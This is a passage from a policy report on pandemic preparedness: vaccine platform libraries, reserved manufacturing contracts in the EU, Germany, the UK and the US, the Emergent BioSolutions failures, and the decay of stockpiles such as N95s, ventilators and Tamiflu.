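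The eleven families are not equally likely to cause the next pandemic, so covering nine of them does not give an 82% chance of covering it. Influenza has caused four pandemics since 1918. If, for illustration, influenza accounted for 35% of the risk and flaviviruses for 5%, CEPI's nine families would cover the other 60%. Influenza does have other protection, because manufacturers update and produce vaccines against it every year.

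The most detailed check on all 11 families is a scorecard from the International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat (IPPS), a temporary body that monitors progress towards the 100-day goal. It tracks vaccines, treatments and tests for 13 viruses, at least one from each family. The latest edition, in the IPPS's *100 Days Mission Implementation Report* (2026), shows that regulators have approved 18 vaccines against H5N1 bird flu and that ten more are in trials. However, it lists no H5N1 treatment in clinical trials, and research funding for the virus was about $50 million in 2024, similar to levels for SARS and MERS before COVID-19.

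No vaccine or treatment is in clinical trials for Hantaan virus, the scorecard's example of the hantavirus family. The secretariat found seven vaccines and three treatments in preclinical research and lists no approved product, though South Korea has long used an older inactivated vaccine. For other viruses, ten vaccine candidates entered first human trials during the year, but only one, against mpox, moved into a late-stage trial. Excluding COVID-19 and the two newly added viruses, research funding for the viruses on the scorecard fell by 29% in the 2024 financial year.

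In May 2026 an outbreak of Andes virus, another hantavirus, sickened 14 people on a cruise ship and killed three, according to the La Jolla Institute for Immunology. Unlike other hantaviruses, Andes virus can spread from person to person. WHO had published research roadmaps for ten virus families a month earlier, and a consortium it set up already covered hantaviruses, but the roadmaps described research that still had to be done. After the outbreak, 21 countries started a joint research programme to speed up vaccines and treatments, according to BioInsights' *Industry Insights* (2026).

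Even a completed Hantaan vaccine might have helped only a little, because Hantaan is an Asian virus that mainly damages the kidneys, while Andes is a South American virus that attacks the lungs. A virus family's place on a priority list is therefore weak evidence that any particular virus in it is well covered. Filoviruses, the family that includes Ebola, are among the best studied, but at the start of the 2026 Bundibugyo outbreak CEPI found no substantial data on that virus from existing rapid platforms. In *Accelerating Action for Pandemic Preparedness in 2026*, a joint statement with CEPI and three other organisations, IPPS concluded that preparation has to include rare and neglected viruses within each family.

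When a virus comes from a family that nobody has prepared for, developers can still use an existing platform, but they would have to find the right antigen during the outbreak and would have no human data from a related vaccine. This is CEPI's slowest case, 200 to 230 days, which assumes that the search for an antigen succeeds. The platform saves manufacturing time whatever the virus, while the benefit of the library depends on whether it covers a suitable relative of the new virus.

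An engineered virus could be even harder to prepare for, because a designer who knew which features a library relied on could try to change them. CEPI plans to prepare for pathogens designed with the help of AI.

### When a good design fails in people

CureVac, a German company, had worked on mRNA for two decades before COVID-19. Its vaccine encoded the same stabilised spike as Moderna's and Pfizer's, so it benefited from both the MERS research and an existing platform. In a trial of about 40,000 people, it prevented only 48% of COVID-19 cases, compared with about 95% for the other two. CureVac withdrew its European application in October 2021.

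CureVac blamed new variants, which were a bigger problem than in the earlier trials. Variants alone are unlikely to explain so large a gap, since the rival vaccines kept much of their protection against the variants of that period. Many outside scientists thought the dose was the main reason. CureVac used natural mRNA without the modified building block, and side effects limited it to 12 micrograms per dose, while Moderna used 100. The failure shows that "mRNA" is too broad a description of a platform, because evidence from one company's recipe may not apply to another's, even if both deliver the same antigen.

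The failure of Moderna's vaccine against cytomegalovirus (CMV), a common infection that can harm unborn babies, is more worrying for the 100-day plan. The vaccine used the same basic technology as the company's COVID-19 vaccine and produced strong neutralising antibodies in earlier trials. In October 2025 Moderna reported that its efficacy in the late-stage trial was between 6% and 23%, depending on how researchers defined an infection. A regulator who had judged the vaccine by its immune response would probably have approved it.

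CMV is an unusually difficult target because it hides in the body for life and can reinfect people who are already immune. The viruses in CEPI's library mostly cause short infections, after which survivors are usually protected, so immune markers should be more reliable for them. Even so, developers have few markers that regulators widely accept, and the International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat recorded no new ones for the viruses on its scorecard over the past year. Each full efficacy trial of a prototype vaccine would help show which markers are reliable, but for rare viruses such trials are possible only during outbreaks.

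### The US cancellations of 2025

The library and the platforms also depend on continued government funding. In May 2025 the US health department cancelled two awards, worth about $766 million in total, for Moderna's mRNA vaccine against H5N1 bird flu. Moderna announced on the same day that the vaccine had produced a strong immune response in an early trial.

In August, the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), the US agency that funds medical products for emergencies, ended 22 mRNA projects, including an inhaled powder vaccine that Emory University was developing. The department valued the projects at about $500 million, though the secretariat thinks this was probably the most the contracts could have paid out, rather than money already committed. The list also included an influenza treatment that uses a different RNA method.

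The health department argued that mRNA vaccines protect poorly against infections of the nose and throat, and that mutations help viruses evade them. It said it would fund other kinds of vaccine, including ones that use whole viruses. The first point is partly true, since protection against catching COVID-19 faded within months, although protection against severe illness lasted longer. But mutation weakens other vaccines too, and developers can update an mRNA vaccine faster than one that requires growing a virus. The argument also concerns vaccines for routine use. In an emergency, a vaccine that prevents deaths and arrives months earlier can be worth having even if a better one comes later.

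The cancellations did serious damage because much of the field relied on US funding. In 2024 the US government was the largest funder of research on ten of the scorecard's 13 viruses, and it provided more than 85% of the money for seven of them. It was the largest funder of vaccine platforms too, on which total spending rose by 30% that year. The United States also closed its antiviral drug discovery centres and ended Project NextGen, a programme for improved COVID-19 vaccines, while Britain, France and Germany reduced their spending on global health.

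The published protein structures and stabilising mutations that the US paid for remain available to everyone, so the early levels of the library are fairly resistant to budget cuts. Trained teams, supplier contracts and half-finished trials are much easier to lose. A company may also hesitate to start again if it thinks the next government could cancel the work.

CEPI prefers to protect each platform by tying it to a product that people buy between outbreaks, which keeps staff and suppliers in work regardless of emergency budgets. One candidate is LASSARAB, a combined vaccine against Lassa fever and rabies. BioInsights reported that the vaccine was safe and produced an immune response to both diseases in interim results from its first human trial. Rabies vaccines already have a steady market, so a manufacturer would have a reason to keep making LASSARAB in years without a Lassa outbreak.

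## Reserved factories, warm production lines and strategic reserves

Sales between outbreaks keep a vaccine factory's workers in practice, but many emergency products have no such market. For those, a government can store finished goods, pay for a warm base (production capacity that stays staffed and runs at a low level), or keep a cold plant (a closed factory that it would have to restart).

### Stockpiles, warm bases and cold plants

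A stockpile gives the fastest start, since the goods only have to be shipped, but it runs out. A factory starts later and can keep producing. Governments often combine the two, holding enough stock to last until the factory delivers:

stock needed = monthly demand × months to first output.

Suppose an emergency requires 10 million doses a month, and holding one dose costs €1 a year in storage, interest and replacement. These figures and those in the table are invented.

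| | Stockpile only | Warm base plus stock | Cold plant plus stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant upkeep per year | none | €30 million | €5 million |
| Time to first factory output | – | 2 months | 12 months |
| Maximum rate | As fast as trucks can deliver, until the stock runs out | 10 million doses a month, indefinitely | 10 million doses a month, once running |
| Yearly cost of covering a 12-month emergency | €120 million | €50 million | €125 million |
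| Yearly cost of covering a 24-month emergency | €240 million | €50 million | €125 million |

The cold plant is cheap to keep, but it supplies nothing in the first year, so the government still has to hold a year's stock. The cold plant therefore makes more sense for goods that are cheap to store. If holding a dose cost 10 cents a year, covering the 24-month emergency would cost €17 million a year with the cold plant, €24 million with the stockpile and €32 million with the warm base.

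Nobody can store a vaccine against a virus that has not yet appeared. For such a threat, the government can stock only ingredients and vials, and each month spent starting up a factory delays the doses by a month. The 100-day plan relies on factories that can switch products within days, which an idle factory cannot do.

### What a reservation contract contains

Under a reservation contract, a government pays a manufacturer an annual fee to keep capacity available. The government pays this readiness premium whether or not an emergency comes, and it buys the vaccines separately.

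The EU's version is EU FAB, a network of vaccine factories that the European Commission set up after COVID-19. HaDEA, the agency that signed the contract, describes two phases in *Framework contract signed under EU4Health to guarantee a fast response* (2023). In the preparedness phase, the factories update equipment, train staff, monitor suppliers and, where necessary, stockpile materials. The crisis phase begins after the EU recognises a public health emergency and the Commission decides to buy vaccines. The factories must then deliver by the deadlines in the purchase contracts.

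Production under a reservation contract cannot start until the contract's activation trigger is met. The Commission's contract with the manufacturer Seqirus lets 17 countries buy up to 27.4 million doses of pandemic flu vaccine, but only once WHO or the EU has declared a flu pandemic, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission offers 17 countries the possibility to purchase over 27 million influenza*. WHO declared COVID-19 an emergency 19 days after the virus's sequence was published, so waiting for a similar trigger would have taken almost a fifth of the 100 days.

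The contract also states a guaranteed volume, usually in doses per year. EU FAB's is 325 million. At that rate, the network alone would take almost three years to make the 900 million doses needed to give each of the EU's 450 million people two doses. The number of doses a line can make also depends on the product. A line that can make 80 million doses of Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine might make only 24 million of Moderna's, which used more than three times as much mRNA per dose.

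The remaining term is priority. European Commission (2022) lists reserved capacity and a priority right to manufacturing as EU FAB's two aims. Without that right, a manufacturer could sell the same production slot to another government in a crisis. When the right is used, the factory's ordinary customers may lose their slots at short notice.

### What Europe pays

HaDEA (2022) gave EU FAB's budget as €160 million a year when it invited bids. Divided by 325 million doses, that is a fee of about 49 cents a year per dose of reserved capacity. In its factsheet, the Commission calls the €160 million the "overall" budget, which would make the fee several times lower. The yearly figure is more likely, since The European Conservative, a partisan outlet, also reported that the signed contract is worth €160 million per year.

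The contract covers six producers in four countries, including Pfizer at its factories in Ireland and Belgium. Pink Sheet's *EU Seeking Firms To Offer ‘Ever-Warm’ Production Capacity For Future Pandemics* described the plan as a network of factories that would work as normal between crises. The EU's 2025 strategy for medical products still relied on this capacity, according to the European Office of Cyprus's *EU Stockpiling and Medical Countermeasures Strategies to strengthen crisis readiness*.

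The strategy also added RAMP UP, a voluntary network that HERA, the Commission's health emergency authority, is now running as a pilot. Companies join for free and tell HERA what they could make in a crisis. This should make it faster to find a manufacturer, but it does not reserve capacity.

Germany's contracts are stricter. Companies must be able to carry out all essential production steps inside Germany, and a federal centre called ZEPAI audits their plans and decides whether they are ready. According to Paul-Ehrlich-Institut's *ZEPAI FAQ*, companies that are not yet ready get up to two years to prepare. A five-year term then begins, which can be extended by one year up to three times.

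Dawn reported that the German government expected to spend up to €2.861 billion through 2029 on contracts with five suppliers. By May 2024 only three contracts were in effect, those with BioNTech, IDT Biologika, and the partnership of Wacker and CordenPharma. These contracts together reserve 160 million mRNA doses and 80 million viral vector doses a year. The contracts with Celonic and with CureVac and GSK were no longer listed. ZEPAI was still overseeing the remaining contracts in December 2025, according to Paul-Ehrlich-Institut (2025).

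The German fee is harder to work out because the €2.861 billion is a ceiling for all five contracts. BioNTech reserved at least 80 million doses a year, according to FDAnews' *Germany and BioNTech Agree on Pandemic Preparedness Contract*, and CureVac and GSK promised up to 80 million. If all five offered 80 million, and the whole sum covered five years of readiness, the fee would be about €1.43 per dose per year, roughly three times the EU's price. Some of the difference probably reflects the cost of preparing factories and keeping every step in one country, and Germany may spend less than the ceiling.

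The UK secured priority access to a Moderna factory without paying a visible fee. In his *2023 Statement on the Moderna Strategic Partnership*, the health secretary Steve Barclay said that Moderna would build the factory in Britain at its own cost under a ten-year partnership. The factory can make 100 million doses a year in normal times and 250 million in an emergency. It has since opened at Harwell, near Oxford. According to Harwell Campus, the science park where it stands, Moderna's chief executive said the project went from concept to operational readiness in under two years.

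The government has not published the price. pharmaphorum's *UK, Moderna formalise 10-year vaccines alliance* gave an estimated value of $1.2 billion for the partnership. That figure may reflect Moderna's spending more than the government's, since the IET, an engineering institution, reported that the company would invest at least £1.1 billion in research. The government also awarded the contract without competition, under an exemption for defence and security, according to a notice on Find a Tender. Outsiders therefore cannot calculate a fee per dose or judge whether another company would have charged less.

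| Scheme | Reserved doses per year | Price | Yearly fee per dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU FAB | 325 million | €160 million a year | about €0.49 |
| Germany | 240 million under three contracts | up to €2.861 billion for the original five | up to about €1.43, if each of the five reserved 80 million doses |
| UK and Moderna | 250 million in an emergency | unpublished | unknown |

CEPI wants access to 1 to 2 billion doses of capacity, much of it for countries that cannot afford contracts like these. At two doses each, this would cover 500 million to 1 billion people, at most about an eighth of the world's population. Reserving the capacity at EU FAB's price would cost between €490 million and €985 million a year. CEPI's whole funding request for 2027 to 2031 is $500 million a year, so even the lower figure would use up almost all of it. CEPI has instead built a network of established manufacturers,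 including the Serum Institute of India, Aspen in South Africa and Bio Farma in Indonesia. These companies already have other customers, so CEPI can pay for equipment and technology transfer without supporting a whole factory. However, their own governments may claim the first doses, as India did in 2021 when it restricted vaccine exports.

### The US manufacturing centres

The United States tried to build a warm base a decade before the EU did. In the 2009 influenza pandemic, the virus spread through the population before vaccine was widely available. The US health department (HHS) concluded that it needed flexible factories that could respond to any known or unknown threat, according to its *Centers for Innovation in Advanced Development and Manufacturing* (2012). In 2012 BARDA, part of HHS, chose three sites, run by Emergent BioSolutions in Baltimore, Novartis (later CSL Seqirus) in North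 Carolina, and Texas A&M University.

Each site was supposed to be able to produce 50 million doses of pandemic flu vaccine within four months. Between emergencies, the sites would make small batches for other developers and train workers. *Public Health Preparedness* (2023), a report by Congress's auditor, the GAO, found that BARDA spent about $400 million building and equipping the sites. The operators added about $205 million.

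BARDA then gave the sites little work. Before the pandemic it placed six orders worth $33 million in total, or about $4 million a year, and the North Carolina site received none. Officials from BARDA and one of the sites told GAO that keeping a single facility ready costs $30 million to $60 million a year. In 2018 an internal review found that two of the three sites were using none of their available capacity and the third was using 7%. The North Carolina site left the programme that year.

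Other companies could have kept the sites busy, but they worried that the government would push them out in an emergency. They were also wary because the sites had no history of making approved products, which raised the risk of delays. BARDA sought money from Congress to sustain the sites, but HHS left the request out of its budgets for 2018 to 2020. BARDA avoided officially declaring sites ready, because it would then have owed them fees that it could not pay.

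When COVID-19 arrived, BARDA spent more than $750 million reserving capacity at the two remaining sites. By the officials' estimate, keeping both ready for the previous five years would have cost $300 million to $600 million. The saving is uncertain because BARDA would still have had to pay for emergency production, but it would have had trained staff and tested quality systems from the start. Instead, the sites had to create those systems before production could begin. GAO reports that none of the sites could make vaccines reliably enough to meet the programme's goal.

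### Emergent's Baltimore plant

In May 2020 the government awarded Emergent a $628 million contract that required the company to keep its reserved capacity ready for manufacturing. *The Coronavirus Vaccine Manufacturing Failures of Emergent BioSolutions* (2022), a staff report from the House of Representatives' Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis, found that BARDA had identified failures in the plant's quality systems the month before, on 1 April. Later in April, inspectors from the US drug regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), reported untrained employees and poor protection against mix-ups. In June the FDA told the company it was not ready for commercial work.

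Emergent's head of manufacturing privately agreed. He told a colleague that he had warned senior executives about quality for several years, and that "room to improve is a huge understatement". The company still signed contracts worth $482 million with Johnson & Johnson and $174 million with AstraZeneca in July. It began making AstraZeneca's vaccine that month without fixing all the problems.

The plant had to hire quickly, and Emergent acknowledged that most of its temporary workers had little or no pharmaceutical experience. In October and November the plant lost seven batches of AstraZeneca's vaccine to microbial contamination, which AstraZeneca's specialists traced partly to poor cleaning. In February 2021, just before an FDA visit, employees removed tags that marked containers with possible quality problems. A month later Emergent reported that it had cross-contaminated the two companies'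 vaccines. Production stopped from April to July, and HHS ended the contract in November.

The FDA released more than 180 million doses that the plant had made before the stoppage. But by August 2022, 525 million doses had been wasted, according to the Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis' *Chairs Clyburn, Maloney Reveal that Quality Failures by Emergent BioSolutions* (2022). The subcommittee's report puts the government's payments at $330 million, while GAO lists $506 million for the order that reserved the capacity. Emergent sold the plant in 2025 for about $36.5 million (Emergent BioSolutions, 2025), about a quarter of what the government had spent on upgrading the company's facilities.

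The two reviews emphasise different causes. GAO blames the years without regular work, but it relies heavily on BARDA officials who had an interest in pointing to a lack of money. The House report, written for the Democratic majority about a contract the Trump administration had awarded, blames the company's management and the officials who ignored the warnings.

The Texas site had also stood mostly idle, and BARDA's audits found poor record keeping and departures from procedure at its main subcontractor, though nothing as serious as in Baltimore. Lack of work probably left both sites unprepared, while Emergent's decision to start production before fixing known faults turned a slow start into a huge loss of vaccine.

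HHS announced in 2022 that it would replace the centres with a partnership called BioMaP, which is meant to include larger manufacturers that stay in practice through their commercial work. GAO warned that the new programme had no dedicated funding either. Companies still feared that the government would take over their factories in an emergency.

### The Strategic Petroleum Reserve

Congress created the US Strategic Petroleum Reserve in 1975, after the Arab oil embargo. It can hold about 714 million barrels of crude oil in salt caverns in Texas and Louisiana. Operators extract the oil by pumping in fresh water, which pushes it to the surface. The government puts the maximum extraction rate at 4.4 million barrels a day, a little over a fifth of US consumption, and expects the first oil to reach the market 13 days after a presidential order. A full reserve would last 162 days at that rate,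 although the flow would slow as the caverns emptied.

In 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, President Biden ordered the sale of 180 million barrels from the US Strategic Petroleum Reserve over six months, or about a million barrels a day. That was roughly a quarter of the reserve's rated speed, so the sale did not show whether it could deliver at the full rate. By mid-2023 the reserve held about 350 million barrels, the lowest level in four decades.

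Running the reserve costs about $200 million a year, or 28 cents per barrel of capacity. At $70 a barrel, a full reserve would also tie up $50 billion, and interest at 4% would add $2 billion a year. Unlike most emergency stocks, oil keeps for decades and holds its value. The government sold the 2022 barrels for about $95 each and later bought some replacements for less.

An oil reserve needs only a small staff to maintain the caverns, pumps and pipelines, so it can sit unused for years without losing much of its capability. The equipment still ages, and the Department of Energy has had to spend more than $1 billion renovating the sites.

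### Ammunition production lines

Artillery shells are much more like vaccines, because a war can exhaust any realistic stockpile and the outcome then depends on factories. Before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the United States was making about 14,000 standard 155-millimetre shells a month. The Army later set a target of 100,000 a month by late 2025. By 2025, after nearly three years and billions of dollars of spending, output had roughly tripled to about 40,000 a month, still well short of the target.

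The United States had kept the basic shell lines running throughout, but it had closed other parts of the supply chain, which are taking longer to rebuild. It stopped making TNT, the explosive in many shells, in 1986 and came to depend on imports. In November 2024 the Army signed a $435 million contract for a new TNT plant in Kentucky, which it expected to open around 2028.

A production line that barely runs can be slow to expand, as happened with the Stinger, a shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missile. The US military had not bought new Stingers for about 18 years, although small foreign orders had kept some production going. When the Army ordered 1,300 in May 2022, some electronic parts were no longer available, so the manufacturer, Raytheon, had to redesign sections of the missile. It also brought back retired employees to teach younger workers how to build it. The Army expected deliveries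 to take until 2026.

Europe had similar difficulties. In March 2023 the EU promised Ukraine a million shells within a year, but it had delivered only about half of them by the deadline. Shortages of explosives and propellant slowed production, as did manufacturers' reluctance to expand without long-term orders. They feared paying for new factories that would stand empty once the war ended. Vaccine makers have the same fear about factories built for a pandemic.

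### How much regular work is enough

Across these cases, factories that made products regularly could expand, though often slowly. Idle factories had lost trained staff, suppliers of specialised parts, or the tested quality systems that regulators require before a factory can sell its products, and money could not replace these quickly. The $750 million BARDA spent in 2020 and 2021 paid for new workers and equipment, but staff at the sites still had to learn commercial production during the emergency.

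The cases do not show how much routine work a factory needs to stay ready for an emergency. In 2018 the US Defense Department's own vaccine facility was using an estimated 38% of its capacity, and reviewers still considered it significantly underused. A factory that is always full can make emergency products only by displacing other medicines. Moderna's British plant falls between the two, with capacity for 100 million routine doses and another 150 million in an emergency. The routine production should keep a core workforce in practice, though Moderna would still need more staff and materials to use the emergency capacity.

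A government that cannot offer regular orders could pay each reserved factory to make a test batch every year. BARDA officials told GAO that a site's capabilities are difficult to assess when it is not making a product, and BARDA oversaw the sites much more closely once they had real work. A test batch would reveal missing parts and untrained staff before an emergency, while an audit of written plans could easily miss them. The batch would need to be large enough to resemble commercial production, because making small clinical batches did not prepare the US sites for it.

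## Stockpiles that expire and preparations for the wrong threat

Stockpiled goods can deteriorate for years before anyone checks them, whereas workers in a busy factory notice when something breaks. Even a stockpile in working order can fail if the emergency calls for something else.

These two problems, decay and mismatch, multiply each other. If a stock loses a share d of its usefulness each year and matches the real threat with probability m, its expected usefulness after t years is

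m(1 − d)^t.

With invented values of d = 0.15 for the yearly loss and m = 0.5 for the chance of a match, the expected usefulness after five years is 0.5 × 0.85^5, or about 0.22. Cutting the yearly loss to 5% would raise it to 0.39, and raising the chance of a match to 90% would raise it to 0.40. Doing both would raise it to 0.70.

### Masks and ventilators in 2020

The Strategic National Stockpile is the US government's reserve of drugs, vaccines and medical supplies. In March 2020, its staff sent out about 90% of the supplies that could help against COVID-19 in three shipments over two weeks, according to the HHS Office of Inspector General's *The Strategic National Stockpile Was Not Positioned to Respond Effectively* (2023). The shipments included about 12 million N95s, masks that filter out at least 95% of fine particles. The health department had estimated that a severe pandemic could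 use up 3.5 billion N95s in a year. At that rate, the shipped masks would have lasted little more than a day.

The stockpile was small partly because officials had released about 85 million N95s during the 2009 influenza pandemic and never replaced most of them. Its former director told Congress that money was short, so the government's expert advisers recommended buying products that no market supplies instead of masks, which hospitals could normally buy themselves. This makes sense for a local disaster, but in a pandemic every hospital needs the same masks at once.

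Some of the supplies hospitals received were unusable. *Hospital Experiences Responding to the COVID-19 Pandemic* (HHS Office of Inspector General, 2020) is based on interviews with administrators at 323 hospitals between 23 and 27 March. A state reserve had sent one hospital 2,300 N95s whose elastic bands had rotted, and an unnamed federal agency had sent another hospital protective equipment that expired in 2010. These are reports from single hospitals, so they don't show how common the problem was.

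The evidence on ventilators is firmer. The contract to maintain the stockpile's machines ran out in late summer 2019, and a dispute over the next one kept the new contractor from starting until late January 2020. *A Ventilator Stockpile, With One Hitch* (The New York Times, 2020) reports that 2,109 ventilators were therefore unavailable when states began asking for them. It counts these on top of the 10,000 machines that the president said were in reserve, whereas KVIA's *The federal government had faulty ventilators. Then the coronavirus hit* puts them at roughly 20% of that reserve. On either count, about a fifth or a sixth of the machines were unusable. A manufacturer said that the units it heard about were not fundamentally broken but had probably gone without maintenance. Some had flat batteries or missing hoses, which are easy to fix when there is no emergency.

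The Department of Veterans Affairs had similar trouble with the emergency caches at its hospitals. By July 2020, all but one of 144 caches had an expired item or lacked some type of protective equipment, according to FEDweek's *Pandemic Revealed that Some VA Emergency Supplies Were Expired, Audit Says*. Only nine hospitals had opened their caches, mostly to get swabs that turned out to be mislabelled and could not be used for COVID-19 tests.

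### Testing and rotating old stock

An expiry date marks the end of the period for which a manufacturer has shown that its product stays stable, but many products last longer. In early 2020 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, advised that several expired N95 models should still protect their wearers if the straps were intact.

The US Defense Department has run a Shelf-Life Extension Program since 1986. Agencies pay the FDA to test samples from stored batches, and if a batch passes, they can keep it past its original expiration date and test it again later, according to FDA's *Expiration Dating Extension*. *Stability profiles of drug products extended beyond labeled expiration dates* (2006) reviewed two decades of results for 122 drugs and 3,005 batches. The consultancy ProPharma (2012) reports that 88% of batches received an extension.

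The savings can be large because replacement is the main cost of holding perishable stock. In the 1980s, GAO's *Medical Readiness* projected that a full 60-day supply of medical goods with expiry dates for the US armed forces would be worth over $390 million and cost more than $110 million a year to replace, about 28% of its value. If testing extended a drug's usable life from four years to eight, the government would replace an eighth of the stock each year instead of a quarter. The Defense Department said in 2023 that the programme had helped it save $1.3 billion, according to Wikipedia's *Shelf Life Extension Program*.

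Auditors sampled 17 batches of stockpiled drugs that were eligible for the shelf-life extension programme and found that the FDA had not accepted nine of them for testing, according to the HHS Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's Shelf Life Extension*.

The alternative is rotation, in which hospitals use the oldest goods in their daily work and new purchases refill the reserve. The largest stock that can be rotated without waste is

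monthly routine use × shelf life in months.

A hospital network that uses 1 million masks a month, each good for 60 months, could in principle rotate a stockpile of 60 million without throwing any away. If it held 600 million, most would expire. Rotation doesn't work for products with almost no routine use, such as anthrax antitoxin, so governments rely on testing or regular replacement.

### How skills, plans and software decay

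Using a stockpile also requires staff who know the procedures, and records of what is stored where. If the supplies, staff and records each become 5% less reliable every year, and a response needs all three, its reliability falls by about 14% a year (1 − 0.95³).

In October 2018 the health department moved the stockpile from the CDC to its preparedness office. The HHS Office of Inspector General found no plan for integrating the two. When COVID-19 arrived, staff were still switching between the two agencies' computer systems, and they had to take time from the response to explain to their new colleagues how they allocated supplies. On 19 March 2020 the White House put a different agency, FEMA, in charge of the federal response, two weeks after regional officials had given states instructions under the old arrangement.

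The stockpile's purchasing plans were also out of date. Because budgets take three years to prepare, a review of the stock in 2016 guided purchases for 2019. The preparedness office then suspended the reviews during a reorganisation, and GAO found that three in a row were missing. Officials reused old recommendations for purchases up to 2022. In May 2024, the main guidance for states on requesting supplies still dated from 2014 and did not reflect the stockpile's move to a different agency, according to Government Executive's *Is the strategic national stockpile ready for the next emergency?* (2024).

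Exercises can expose this kind of decay, but they do not repair it. In August 2019 the health department ran Crimson Contagion, a four-day rehearsal of an influenza pandemic. Participants were unclear about which agency did what, and concluded that the world's factories could not meet demand for protective equipment and that other countries would keep their own supplies. The department circulated these findings in January 2020, the month of the first US COVID-19 cases. Reviews of the 2009 pandemic and the 2014 Ebola epidemic had already warned about the lack of domestic mask production, so the late report only partly excuses the failure to act.

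Research programmes also lapse. The International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat reports that several candidate treatments, including favipiravir and remdesivir, have dropped out of its pipeline as outbreaks waned or companies changed strategy. It also considers that the arrangements for activating a rapid response have not been tested enough.

### Preparing for H5N1 and getting H1N1

From 2003 the H5N1 strain of bird flu spread through poultry in Asia and killed about 60% of the people with confirmed infections. Governments drew up pandemic plans with this virus in mind. Many planners expected a severe pandemic to start in South-East Asia, and some hoped to stop the first cluster of cases with antiviral drugs. The United States stockpiled millions of doses of H5N1 vaccine.

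In April 2009 scientists identified a new H1N1 virus, which had come from pigs and was already spreading in Mexico and the United States. It had spread too far to be contained at its first cluster, and the H5N1 vaccine was no use against it. The virus was much milder than planners had feared, though it killed an estimated 150,000 to 575,000 people in its first year.

Other preparations did carry over. The US released millions of doses of antiviral drugs from its stockpile. European regulators had already approved "mock-up" vaccines based on H5N1, so manufacturers only had to change the strain, and the first H1N1 versions received approval in September 2009.

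The plans were least suited to the pandemic's severity. Many governments had ordered two doses per person because people had needed two in H5N1 trials, but one was enough for most adults, and many doses went unused. The WHO's pandemic declaration, which activated some of the purchase contracts, depended on how widely the virus had spread, not how dangerous it was.

### The dispute over Tamiflu

Oseltamivir, sold by Roche as Tamiflu, is a pill that blocks an enzyme influenza viruses use to spread between cells. It works against many strains, so it appealed to governments that did not know which strain would cause the next pandemic. Britain spent £424 million on it between 2006 and 2013. Britain later wrote off £74 million of the stock because the health service had kept poor records of how it was stored during the 2009 pandemic.

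Cochrane, a network that reviews medical evidence, questioned whether Tamiflu was worth stockpiling. The claim that the drug prevented serious complications rested largely on an analysis of ten trials, eight of them unpublished, funded by its maker, Roche. Cochrane's reviewers spent years asking Roche for the full trial reports and received them in 2013. Their 2014 review found that Tamiflu shortened symptoms in adults by about 17 hours, from 7 days to 6.3. They found no reliable evidence that it reduced hospital admissions, and estimated that it made about one in 22 adults vomit.

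Dobson and colleagues read the evidence differently in 2015. With funding from Roche, they pooled the company's trials and looked only at patients with confirmed influenza. Among these patients, 0.6% of those on the drug were hospitalized, compared with 1.7% of those on a placebo. Cochrane had counted everyone treated, including people whose symptoms had another cause. The confirmed cases better show the drug's effect on influenza, while Cochrane's approach is closer to what happens when doctors prescribe based on symptoms. Cochrane's reviewers also suspected that the drug affects the antibody tests used to confirm infection, which would bias the results for confirmed cases.

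Neither analysis could settle whether Tamiflu saves lives in a pandemic, because few people in these trials became seriously ill. The best evidence on deaths comes from Muthuri and colleagues (2014), who studied about 29,000 patients admitted to hospital with the 2009 virus. The odds of dying were about half as high for patients treated within two days of falling ill as for those treated later or not at all. The study was observational, so differences between the patients may explain some of the gap, and Roche funded it too. Tamiflu probably helps somewhat if people take it early, but the evidence for a large effect is weak. The formula above therefore needs another factor for how well the product works when it is fresh and matches the threat. Governments bought Tamiflu before anyone had measured this well.

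### Britain's influenza plan

*Module 1 report* (Hallett, 2024), from Britain's public inquiry into the pandemic, concluded that the country had "prepared for the wrong pandemic". It found that the government's only pandemic strategy dated from 2011, dealt with a single type of pandemic, and was "virtually abandoned on its first encounter" with COVID-19. In October 2019, an international index had ranked Britain second in the world for health security, behind the United States.

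The choice of influenza was defensible, since for a century it had caused every pandemic on the scale planners feared. The larger error was to build the plan around features particular to influenza. The strategy assumed that nobody could stop the virus from spreading, so the government had no system for testing, tracing and isolating that it could expand quickly. US exercises had also left out diagnostic testing, because planners expected to recognise cases by their symptoms, but people without symptoms turned out to spread COVID-19.

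Health officials had a chance to notice this in 2016, when they rehearsed a response to an outbreak in England of MERS, a coronavirus. The exercise raised questions about quarantine and contact tracing. Hallett found that governments had not learned enough from past exercises and outbreaks, and that advice to ministers suffered from groupthink.

Britain might have handled an influenza pandemic badly as well. A large influenza exercise, also in 2016, found that the country could not cope with a severe pandemic, and most of the lessons from it had still not been fully acted on in 2020. The failure was therefore partly due to decay in a plan that would have been inadequate even for influenza.

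*UK prepared for the wrong pandemic* (The National, 2024) reports that Hallett recommended a new strategy, with a nationwide exercise at least every three years. In autumn 2025 the government ran a national exercise based on an invented enterovirus, which tested the plans against something other than influenza.

### When general capabilities are the better choice

The usual answer to the risk of preparing for the wrong threat is to invest in capabilities that help against many threats. After the inquiry reported, the Oxford epidemiologist Christophe Fraser called for long-term investment in the ability to respond to new pathogens, according to Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to report from module 1 of the Covid inquiry*. US officials had made flexibility one of five criteria for ranking products in the stockpile. Even so, most of the nearly $5 billion they spent on the stockpile from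 2015 to 2021 went to anthrax and smallpox products, according to Homeland Security Today's *HHS Should Address Strategic National Stockpile Requirements and Inventory Risks*.

Suppose a specific product works fully when it matches the threat and not at all otherwise, while a general tool always provides a share g of that benefit. At the same cost and rate of decay, the general tool is better when g is greater than m. It can be better even when g is lower than m if people use it routinely, because routine use slows decay. With g = 0.4 and a yearly loss of 5%, the general tool's expected usefulness after five years is 0.31, compared with 0.22 for the specific stock in the first example. Laboratories, contact tracers and trial networks are good examples of general tools that people use routinely.

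The argument fails when half the strength gives much less than half the benefit. If each person infected with a virus passes it to three others every five days, general measures that halve transmission lower that number to 1.5, and the outbreak keeps growing. A matched vaccine that cuts transmission by 75% lowers it to 0.75, and the outbreak shrinks. With the general measures, cases would take about 85 days to grow from 1,000 to a million, instead of 31. The extra time is valuable if a vaccine is on the way, but 85 days is still short of 100.

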